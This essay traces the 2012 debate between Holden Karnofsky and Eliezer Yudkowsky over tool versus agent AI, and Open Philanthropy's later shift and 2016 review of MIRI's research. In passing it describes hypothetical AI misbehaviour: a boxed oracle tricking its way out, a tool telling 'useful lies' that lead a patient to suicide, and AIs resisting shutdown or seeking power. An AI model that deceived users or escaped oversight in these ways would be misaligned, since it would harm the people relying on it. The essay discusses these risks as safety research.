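If programmers can separate an AI's calculations from its actions, they can leave out the actions. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. *Tools versus agents*, a post about Karnofsky's distinction, gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and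 comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool is attractive because a person would see the first plan before anything happened.

The institute had already discussed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, but Karnofsky thought it always pictured the oracle as an agent that was locked in a box and might try to trick its way out. His tool would have no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. He thought people should expect AGI to be a tool by default, because nearly all software already worked that way. A tool could also help researchers test utility functions safely if they later wanted to build an agent. He guessed that this was why few AI experts seemed worried, but he had abandoned that idea by the time he wrote about it for Open Philanthropy in 2016.

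Some people had told Karnofsky that an AGI would have to come from a program that improves itself, and that such a program would be an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Others said that a tool would have to act in order to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend that people collect more. People could gradually drop some of their checks, he added, as they saw that the recommendations were safe.

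Finally, somebody might build an agent to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that such a person would already be ignoring common sense about safety and would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures rather than a theory. Muehlhauser pointed out that even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh might still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky's answer applies to a reckless seventh team, but not to one that wants an agent for ordinary reasons, takes reasonable care, and would gladly use a good theory if one existed.

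### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky's short program went through every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps does not check every possible route, and that no computer could check every option for really hard problems. A route planner can use a search method called A*, which estimates how far each point is from the destination and tries the most promising paths first. Some faster versions guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one, so the route the user sees depends on the details of the method. In the same way, an AGI's answer to a hard question would depend partly on which plans its method made easy to find.

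Yudkowsky also doubted that copying human prediction onto faster hardware would be enough. Researchers took about thirty years to establish that a Rubik's Cube can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer. They had to understand the puzzle's structure and write new programs to search it, because intuition was not enough. A planner that could do better than humanity on such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. He thought people should respect that ability even in a machine that never modified itself.

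This was a good reply to the program as Karnofsky had written it, and it explained Tallinn's worry about the prediction step. It did not show that a planner would act on the outside world while thinking, since a computer can write and run new programs without an internet connection. But Karnofsky had treated prediction as a formula like any other, and it is harder to be sure what an inventive researcher will do than what a formula will do.

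The display step was not simple either. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible games. If a tool outputs a DNA sequence predicted to make a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way of checking the prediction. The user could ask for plans that people can understand, but then the tool has to select its explanations by predicting their effect on a human reader.

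Yudkowsky borrowed an example of how this might go wrong from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will soon die and that nothing can prevent it. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and so counts as an excellent answer. A tool scored on how good the final outcome is, and not on whether the patient understands the situation correctly, might tell useful lies. If it is scored on the patient's happiness, it might recommend drugs.

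These examples assume that the tool chooses its words for their effects. Karnofsky had imagined a display more like a map, which is the same for every viewer. Yudkowsky argued that a map is a poor model for explaining a plan that no human could have thought of.

Yudkowsky was more impatient with the charge that the institute had neglected tool AI. Karnofsky had written that its silence on the subject was one of the things that bothered him most. He had found one essay in which Yudkowsky considered an AI that only answers questions and argued that even such an AI would need goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky thought the passage vague. Yudkowsky replied, in a remark Muehlhauser later quoted, that every critic had a different obvious solution. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AIs, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity.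 The standard AI textbook discussed AI risk for three and a half pages without proposing tool AI.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally makes suggestions and waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares within microseconds. People notice the software they interact with, but engineers usually leave humans out when their advice costs too much or adds too little. This was Yudkowsky's best answer to the idea that AGI would be a tool by default. Neither this argument nor the list of famous people who had not proposed tool AI addresses whether tools are safer.

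Yudkowsky thought his most important point was that the discussion itself needed specialists. In his view, a Friendly AI researcher can read the equations for an AI and see what it would do in the real world. This skill would be as useful for building a tool as for building an agent, because both would need a model of the world and a way to represent what the user wants. Deciding whether to build a tool at all would take the same skill. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that an expert who helps an orange company sell more fruit could not help a banana company. He also reminded Karnofsky that some people see no point in having a whole organisation for rating charities, because they do not know what they are missing.

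This is a reasonable case for having such specialists, but it does not show that the institute employed them, which was what a donor needed to know. Yudkowsky, the specialist in this dispute, also admitted that he had not made much progress on saying precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion. The two men disagreed mainly about the size of that gain.

### AIXI as a tool

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more precise description of how to use AIXI, a model of an ideal agent, as a tool. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no instructions for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. After doing this many times with good results, they could automate more of the process.

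Yudkowsky had two main objections. The first was that AIXI can only maximise some function of its own inputs, such as the signal from a camera, so nobody can give it a goal in the outside world. The second was that AIXI predicts its inputs by considering a huge range of possible programs, which may represent the world in terms people can't understand, so no simple procedure could print its reasons.

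He also saw a problem with asking a tool about a plan's effects. Every action has a huge number of effects, and a person wants to hear only about those that matter. Suppose a plan would free a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A tool without information about how people value music might never mention the loss. This may be the strongest argument in the exchange, because a tool that has to pick out the important effects already needs a good deal of information about what people care about, which is much of what a theory of Friendliness was meant to supply.

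Karnofsky answered that he had chosen AIXI only because it was unusually precise, and that ordinary software developers had often overcome such difficulties. He gave the example of Google Maps, which also works from limited inputs. He couldn't have followed its raw calculations, but its map shows him what he needs to know. He asked why AGI should be different.

Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side has a favourite comparison and nobody can settle which one applies, but he offered a comparison of his own. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to say why it recommended a particular film. He planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers and expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty.

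Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix programmers had good ways of seeing why their system made its recommendations. He asked for detailed examples of existing software for which his approach had failed and developers had needed something closer to a proof in advance. Another commenter suggested cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation software. Cryptography is an awkward example for both men. Its developers insist on proofs, but Wei Dai had brought it up because the proofs so often turn out to be wrong.

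### How much had to be true

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was much more specific than it looked, because it seemed to depend on a sudden jump to AGI. Computers were already far better than people at some tasks, and the number of such tasks was growing. He thought specialised AI might change the world, or improve research on AI safety, so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

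He also suspected that intelligence and Friendliness might be inseparable in practice. As far as he knew, Watson's programmers could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. An AI that passed such tests might also have learned much of what people want. He saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

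Amodei had expressed a similar doubt on the phone call. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they expected. He said the actions they thought would defuse it might even be the most likely to set it off.

Muehlhauser answered in July that the case for the institute did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and improve them so easily, and that they would not necessarily do what people want. Research could make a good outcome more likely, and it might take so long that it should start now. The institute's researchers would not commit to one design, and part of their job would be to work out which research was likely to stay relevant. This scenario is far less specific, but the same broad description of the mission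 had led Karnofsky to demand a more impressive team.

Muehlhauser also argued that Karnofsky's warning about untested theories depended on the argument for tool AI. The institute had always said that Friendly AI was very hard, but thought that not trying would be even worse. The difficulty was a reason not to try only if there was a safer alternative, and tool AI was the only one Karnofsky had described. If Yudkowsky had shown that tools were not much safer, the warning no longer counted against trying to build Friendly AI.

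Karnofsky disagreed. He wrote that even if tools were no safer, somebody might find a better approach later, perhaps using technology that did not exist yet. Meanwhile, he argued, the institute was promoting one approach that he considered highly dangerous. Muehlhauser replied that the institute was considering several approaches.

Muehlhauser was right that the warning needs an alternative, but besides tool AI, Karnofsky could recommend waiting until people understood AGI better. That is good advice if progress is gradual but bad advice if AGI arrives suddenly, so his warning depended at least as much on his view of how AI would develop as on tools. He did not expect the institute to do much damage, because he thought its theory would most likely have no effect.

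### Tool AI in hindsight

Karnofsky had made two distinct predictions, that an AGI need not be an agent and that people would mostly choose not to make it one.

The first prediction looks fairly good. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), Ben West asked readers how the debate had turned out, and one of them credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI. Chatbots such as ChatGPT could discuss almost any subject, and at first they did little except produce text. But they were not quite the tools he had described. They did not list possible actions with a score for each, and researchers still cannot fully explain how they reach their answers, so Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on that point.

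Another reader of West's post noticed that a chatbot usually understands an instruction as the user meant it. MIRI had used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the room because he told it to fill a cauldron. The reader thought a robot running on a language model would fill the cauldron and stop. This supports Karnofsky's suspicion that some Friendliness might come with intelligence, although the reader still worried about AIs that deceive people or seek power.

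The second prediction turned out badly. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argued that tools would be less intelligent and less economically valuable than agents. The reader who gave Karnofsky credit in 2023 thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning their models into agents as fast as they could. The leading AI companies now sell agents that carry out long software projects with little supervision. A simple way to build one closely resembles Tallinn's master program, with a short loop that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model.

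Karnofsky had told Tallinn that Google Maps would never drive a car unless someone connected the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Connecting them was difficult, but many reasonable people wanted to do it, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Karnofsky had also assumed that anyone who rushed to build an agent would be too reckless to care about a theory of safety. The companies that build agents employ many safety researchers, who could use such a theory if it applied to the companies' existing systems.

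## 2013 to 2016: how the funder's standards changed

Karnofsky kept talking to MIRI after he declined to recommend it. By January 2014 MIRI had published four conversations with him, and Muehlhauser (2014) added a fifth, *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy*, that February. Two of the first four show most clearly what he still doubted about MIRI and what he had begun to accept.

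### MIRI's strategy, October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to ask what MIRI was doing and why. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford University, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, also took part (MIRI, 2014). The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, begins with Karnofsky admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy, though he didn't really know what it was.

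Yudkowsky told them that MIRI would work on the problem of Friendly AI because civilisation was not dealing with it. MIRI would find people who could work through the theoretical problems, raise money to pay them and hold research workshops. It would leave community-building as far as possible to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate group that trained people in reasoning. Muehlhauser added that he had switched MIRI to technical research at the start of 2013 partly because nobody else was going to do it. He also found that technical research attracted more capable people than essays on strategy did, and that academics received it better.

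Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI should plan to build a Friendly AI itself or publish research for anyone to use, whether solving the technical problems it worked on would help in either case, and whether it was trying to attract the right people. Yudkowsky had never had much hope that MIRI could hand useful results to an AI project that, thirty years from then, was about to destroy the world. He thought whoever built the AI would have to work with safety in mind from the start.

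Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard a problem for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He wanted it to "become a field like string theory", with a large and varied community of brilliant academics. Yudkowsky liked the idea, but could not see how everyone would learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier.

They also disagreed about whether academics could do the work. Yudkowsky had noticed that, unlike computer security researchers, people who proposed theories of Friendly AI hardly ever tried to break them. Karnofsky replied that people say foolish things about any subject that has no established field, and that academics would criticize their own ideas well enough once they took the subject seriously. Amodei pointed out that Yudkowsky's reasoning was circular, because his evidence that he had a rare skill came entirely from Friendly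 AI, and whether Friendly AI was worth studying was itself in dispute. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky judged other people's ability by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious.

This was a serious problem for a funder, because if only people who already shared MIRI's outlook could recognise good work on Friendly AI, no outside reviewer could tell a donor whether MIRI's work was good.

Late in the meeting, Karnofsky noticed that they had not discussed MIRI's research agenda. They had only touched on its best-known problem, the Löbian obstacle. Roughly, an AI that relies on formal proofs has trouble proving that it can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered solving this a necessary step towards safe AI. Yudkowsky said the problem might never come up in a real AI, and that he valued it because it was precise enough for other people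 to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and had misunderstood it every time. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn what people want.

Steinhardt and Yudkowsky then spent the rest of the session on one example, an AI that pursues a goal but does not stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt thought other problems had to come first. Earlier, Yudkowsky had suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt had told him they were "the hottest thing around". Three months later, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014) discussed why MIRI had trouble reaching other researchers. Steinhardt blamed differences in culture and communication, and said he would start from badly engineered software and the world's growing reliance on autonomous systems.

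### Existential risk, January 2014

Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again on 16 January 2014. According to the summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), they talked for several pages of transcript before realizing that they were using "existential risk" in different senses. Karnofsky thought it meant an event that kills everyone more or less at once, while Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser meant anything that leaves humanity far short of its potential, including a future in which people never settle other planets.

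Karnofsky preferred to talk about global catastrophes in general. In the transcript by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), he argued that the growth in living standards since the Industrial Revolution was unusual and poorly understood, so any unprecedented disaster might end that growth permanently. Yudkowsky answered that a disaster with a 90% chance of ruining the long-run future is ninety times worse than one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate such chances well enough to apply it.

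Karnofsky pressed hardest on neglectedness, meaning how little money and effort a problem already receives. People kept citing Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" to him. The essay argues from the vast number of possible future lives that reducing existential risk matters most, but it does not consider whether anybody is already working on the risks. Karnofsky thought many of MIRI's supporters had therefore reached a possibly correct conclusion without checking it against the real world. Yudkowsky agreed with the complaint and offered to issue a joint statement.

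Karnofsky also defended giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. He said that people have a good record of improving the future by doing obvious good and a bad record of planning it. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that the economic growth from such work might speed up ordinary AI research more than safety research, because ordinary AI research is easier to divide among many people. They were much less sure of this than of their main arguments.

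Yudkowsky then asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he funded work on dangers such as AI and bioterrorism. Karnofsky said the amount was less than Good Ventures had, and added, "I think we're probably going to do something." So he was already inclined to fund the field before the events he later said had changed his mind.

The meeting did change his mind about MIRI's staff, and he stopped associating them with Pascal's mugging. He concluded that they generally expected to show that the scenarios they cared about were at least 1% or 10% likely, which was much the same as what they had told him in 2011.

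### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

GiveWell had been gathering opinions on catastrophes for some time. It published notes of a September 2013 conversation with Carl Shulman, formerly of the Singularity Institute, whose reasoning particularly impressed Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2013). In January 2014 GiveWell began a short investigation of AI. Karnofsky had moved to San Francisco in 2013 and was meeting more people who worked in the field. He gathered that their colleagues mostly took no interest in MIRI's concerns or feared looking unserious, and often had no particular argument against those concerns. By June he guessed that researchers were neglecting the problem without good reason.

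Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very close to MIRI's, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He would have bet that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that public figures instead praised it, and that Stuart Russell agreed that making an AI's goals match human values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his distinction between tools and agents.

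GiveWell paused its investigation to wait for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit staffed by volunteers. Many participants signed an open letter afterwards. Karnofsky considered the letter too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but reports from the conference convinced him that experts had no strong unvoiced objections.

This was a reasonable test of his 2012 theory. If AI researchers had been keeping good counterarguments to themselves, a widely discussed book and a conference gave them good reason to speak up. But it tested only whether the danger deserved attention, not whether MIRI's mathematics would reduce it.

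### The Future of Life Institute grant

After the conference, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI invited proposals for the first $6 million or so. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy made AI one of its priorities among global catastrophic risks. It then contributed $1,186,000 to FLI's grant round, which was the first to offer mainstream academics money specifically for this subject. Open Philanthropy was in effect funding the academic field that Karnofsky had urged MIRI to help create.

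FLI received nearly 300 applications. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round proposals with help from Amodei, who was by then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and joined FLI's review panel. They decided that $6 million would leave too many good proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the panel's final meeting in late June, looked mainly at the proposals near the cut-off, and chose a sum that would fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

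Open Philanthropy explained that the extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk had required FLI to spend $2 million in each of three years. Since most applicants asked for about the same amount every year, FLI would have struggled to spend all of the money if it chose any projects shorter than three years.

FLI funded 37 projects. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, Amodei had argued for eleven proposals that would otherwise probably have failed in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that his advice was useful, but this is weak evidence because he sat on the panel.

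About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After a year, six of these seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy did not name them, because it wanted to give frank impressions without harming anyone's reputation. One of the 37 was Benja Fallenstein's project at MIRI on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, but readers cannot tell whether it would have been funded without Open Philanthropy's money. In 2016, however, Open Philanthropy published its opinion of MIRI by name.

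Open Philanthropy had some complaints about the process. FLI had implied that more of the first-round proposals were very strong than actually were. It had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have deterred some leading institutions and left deep learning, the training of large neural networks, under-represented. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was more worried that academics would relabel work they meant to do anyway as AI safety. Karnofsky's plan to recruit academics carried this risk, because researchers who don't choose problems for their importance may take the money and continue their existing work.

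### What Karnofsky took back

During 2015 Karnofsky came to expect very powerful AI sooner than he had before. He worried for a while that Musk's gift and the success of Bostrom's book had drawn so much attention to AI risk that it was no longer neglected, but decided that it still was. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) announced on 6 May that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He was most interested in "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy called its work on AI risk a larger bet than it was placing on any other cause, though not necessarily a larger sum of money.

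On 6 September 2016, Karnofsky explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* how he had gone from sceptic to advocate. He had changed his mind about AI risk, the effective altruism community, and how much weight to give metrics and feedback loops.

On AI risk, he mainly changed his mind about experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has a community of qualified people, and that if those people did not support MIRI, they probably had strong reasons they hadn't bothered to write down. He now believed that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He had also become less confident in the tool approach, though he still thought it had some potential. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, might make agents easier to build than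 tools, and deep learning made it hard to see why a system does what it does.

Holden Karnofsky had once suspected that he liked the effective altruists' arguments because of a weakness in himself, and had tried to become more like people with conventional achievements. By 2016 he had concluded that successful people were often too busy to think about such questions, and that their good habits could not make up for this. That conclusion undermines his 2012 demand for outside achievements. He also thought the community had been right early about AI, and that MIRI had become better run and more focused.

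Finally, he no longer thought a project needed feedback loops to do much good. GiveWell Labs had reviewed 100 claimed philanthropic successes, and more of them than he expected had worked roughly as planned without much feedback. He had also been reading history, and admired how many of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's views, such as his support for equal rights for women, looked right two centuries later. He admitted he had not kept good records of this reading. Such evidence is also especially likely to mislead, since people remember the reformers who turned out to be right. Karnofsky considered this objection but doubted that it explained everything, because several of the philanthropic successes came from a few very large foundations.

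He kept many of his earlier views. He still thought feedback loops were powerful and that effective altruists gave them too little weight. He still recommended GiveWell's top charities to people with little time, and rejected the claim that anyone who cares about future generations must give elsewhere. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it sounded logical and had no obvious flaw. He also didn't think he had been unreasonable before, since he had changed his mind in response to new evidence and had not discovered any simple mistake.

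In 2016 he did not mention his earlier estimate of a 90% chance that an AGI built on an untested theory would cause a catastrophe, or say that MIRI's research was good. If experts have no good reason for ignoring a group, their silence is not evidence against it, but a donor still needs some evidence in its favour.

### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy had already named its new approach "hits-based giving" that April. This meant supporting projects that would probably fail, in the hope that a few enormous successes would make up for the rest. It was willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. One of its examples of a hit was the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and, by some accounts, saved over a billion people from starvation.

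Suppose that $1 million can either prevent 500 deaths for certain or buy a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both options prevent 500 deaths on average, so Open Philanthropy would consider them equally good. Now suppose the risky project could prevent 20,000 deaths, but only one program officer believes it has a 10% chance of success and everyone else thinks it is worthless. If the officer is right, the project prevents 2,000 deaths on average. A quarter of 2,000 is 500, so the funder should back the project if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the officer is right, even though a majority vote would reject it.

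Karnofsky expected the best opportunities to be ideas that most experts did not already like, because somebody else would probably have funded the ones they did. Open Philanthropy would still consider it a bad sign if no expert agreed with its view, but when experts disagreed, it had to be willing to side with some of them. It deliberately gave a lot of weight to the judgment of individual program officers, and did not expect them to be able to justify every grant fully in writing.

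The weakness of this approach is that it is hard to tell how often the officer is right. If the officer is right one time in three, each such grant has about a 3% chance of success, and there is a 36% chance that thirty of them would all fail. A funder could wait decades without learning whether it had trusted the right person. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, asked for a study of how often this kind of giving succeeds and offered $1,500 to get one done.

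In 2012 Karnofsky had no sense of how likely the institute was to succeed. Under hits-based giving, a program officer or adviser could estimate this, so the funder had to decide whose judgement to trust.

### The advisers and their ties

The published documents show no open search for Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and Karnofsky already knew some of them. Amodei had joined Karnofsky's 2011 phone call with Jaan Tallinn and, like Nick Beckstead, had commented on a draft of the 2012 essay. Steinhardt was discussing MIRI with Karnofsky by 2013.

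Paul Christiano had worked on MIRI's research. At the October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser said that Christiano was writing a journal article based on a result from a MIRI workshop, and Yudkowsky mentioned Christiano's theory as one possible way around the Löbian obstacle. Christopher Olah, the fourth adviser, did not take part in these conversations.

The FLI round created more ties. Christiano led one of the winning projects, and the grant also supported a workshop that Steinhardt ran at a machine learning conference in 2016. Daniel Dewey helped FLI run the round. Open Philanthropy then paid him to survey the field and later hired him as its program officer for AI. Muehlhauser had meanwhile left MIRI for GiveWell. Karnofsky shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and knew many more effective altruists than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky thought his changing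 social circle had a minor influence on his views.

These ties did not all favour MIRI. Amodei and Steinhardt had spent much of the 2013 meeting arguing against its view of AI, and Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky that he would choose different problems. A donor might worry that friendship would make them lenient in assessing MIRI, but might worry just as much that they had already decided against its approach.

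Open Philanthropy publicly defended such arrangements. The people who know an obscure subject best often know each other, and Karnofsky wrote that if he asked his friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose some of the opinions he valued most. As safeguards, staff had to tell decision-makers about their relationships, look for the best counterarguments, and consult colleagues who had no such ties. Until August 2017, two months before its second grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy also wrote publicly about personal relationships with the groups it funded.

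## 2016: how the review of MIRI's research was set up

Open Philanthropy's external reviewers and technical advisers read much of the same work by MIRI, but Nick Beckstead asked the two groups different questions about it.

### The Agent Foundations agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research plans in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted to know how to build an AI that reliably pursues its assigned goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make an AI that lets its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda concerns the first problem, which they called highly reliable agent design. They compared their task to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a machine could in principle play chess by searching the tree of possible games. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand the full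 search know what their shortcuts should approximate. MIRI wanted a similar account of reasoning and decision-making in general before anyone built a machine more capable than people.

The agenda had six topics, and the work under review dealt with two of them. The first was logical uncertainty. Someone may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of, because working it out would take too long. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. The second, which includes the Löbian obstacle, was how a reasoner can trust another system that reasons in much the same way, or better.

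Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose problems that few other people were studying, which made sense for a small charity but added to the shortage of qualified reviewers. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still called MIRI's approach to AI safety one of the most controversial and ambitious.

MIRI adopted the name "Agent Foundations" only in July 2016, to distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine learning, according to a note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The second agenda would take up about half of MIRI's time, according to its *New paper* (2016). Open Philanthropy did not examine the second agenda thoroughly because MIRI had done very little work on it, so a new grant would pay for a good deal of research that the review did not cover.

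### How the papers were chosen

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

1. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about getting a theorem-proving program to reason about its own proofs.
2. *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, is about making good guesses at answers that take too long to compute.
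3. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that respects the logical relations between them.
4. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about learning to predict results that may arrive after any length of time.
5. Logical induction was a newer method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. MIRI had not written it up and presented it in person.

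All five belong to highly reliable agent design, and all but the first concern logical uncertainty. None is about how an AI could learn what people want, the problem that had excited Jacob Steinhardt in 2013.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour newer staff when choosing the papers, because it wanted to know whether the next person MIRI hired would be likely to do valuable work. That was a sensible question, since it was considering a larger grant that would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. But favouring newer staff made the review a poorer test of the best work MIRI could do. Yudkowsky, for instance, was not an author of any of the four papers.

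The preference for newer staff also helped with a conflict of interest. Some of MIRI's older work might have included collaborations with Christiano, and Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid confusion about his role.

Soares would have chosen a slightly different set of papers. In an email to Beckstead, which Soares (2016) printed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, he said he had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result. His list also included a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which is roughly the problem of how agents can learn to predict one another when each must treat the others' actual strategies as possible. He expected that paper to impress reviewers more than the theorem-proving paper or Kosoy's draft. It built on research that Fallenstein and Taylor had done with Christiano, which may be why Open Philanthropy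 left it out.

### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two of the four technical advisers also reviewed each written paper. Logical induction had no external review, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey heard the result in person and reviewed it.

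| Work | External reviews | Internal reviews | Reviews published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 9 |

The external reviews add up to seven, although Open Philanthropy, MIRI and Soares all counted eight external reviewers. The theorem-proving paper had only one external reviewer because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone with the right background.

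Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially how it might make advanced AI safer, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Once the reviews were in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers spent a day discussing them. Beckstead separately asked MIRI about its management, staffing and budget.

Christiano was then at the University of California, Berkeley, Steinhardt at Stanford, Amodei at OpenAI and Olah at Google Brain. These advisers knew far more about AI safety than most professors did, but they had research plans of their own. MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant that all four had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and that Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund work on the problems it described. Open Philanthropy was therefore relying on people with a rival view of which problems mattered, though scientists often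 review their competitors' work.

The advisers' opinions were also not fully independent. One adviser added a paragraph to a review after talking to other reviewers, and another answered a question partly by agreeing with an essay by Christiano. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also means that the advisers' opinions together provide less evidence than independent opinions would.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the seventeen reviews, including every external review of the three finished papers. Only three of the four advisers agreed to have their reviews published, and two internal reviews of these papers are missing. Open Philanthropy did not publish the four reviews of Kosoy's draft or the two of logical induction, so outsiders could not check the comments on the result MIRI considered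 its most impressive.

### The questions

The form for external reviewers had sections on novelty, technical quality, significance and clarity. Reviewers were asked whether anyone else was pursuing similar questions, whether the argument was logically defensible, and whether the paper drew on the right earlier work. They were also asked, "How hard would it be for someone else to derive results like these?" The suggested answers ranged from about a month's work for a graduate student in the reviewer's department to six months' work that only a few people in the field could do.

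This was a clever question for a funder to ask, because Beckstead could understand the answer without following the mathematics. But it measured how hard a problem was to solve once posed, and Yudkowsky had warned Open Philanthropy before the review that much of the value of MIRI's work lay in posing problems clearly. He expected the ideas that eventually worked in a real AI to be simple enough that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." That may be true, but reviewers would react the same way to a trivial idea, so their answers could not show whether MIRI's simple results were important.

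The external reviewers had to answer a question on the form about significance, which was whether the results shed light on "standards for good reasoning under deductive limitations", meaning limits on how much a reasoner can work out. Beckstead told MIRI that the reviewers would not have to say whether the results reduced the danger from AI. This meant that a professor who thought that danger imaginary could still answer fairly.

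The advisers had a different form, on which comments on novelty and difficulty were optional and significance was marked as the most important section. They were asked whether the obstacle MIRI was trying to overcome was real and then, assuming it was, how much the paper helped. This meant an adviser who rejected MIRI's agenda could still give it credit for progress. Advisers were also asked whether other approaches or people might do better, and how promising the work was compared with other AI safety research.

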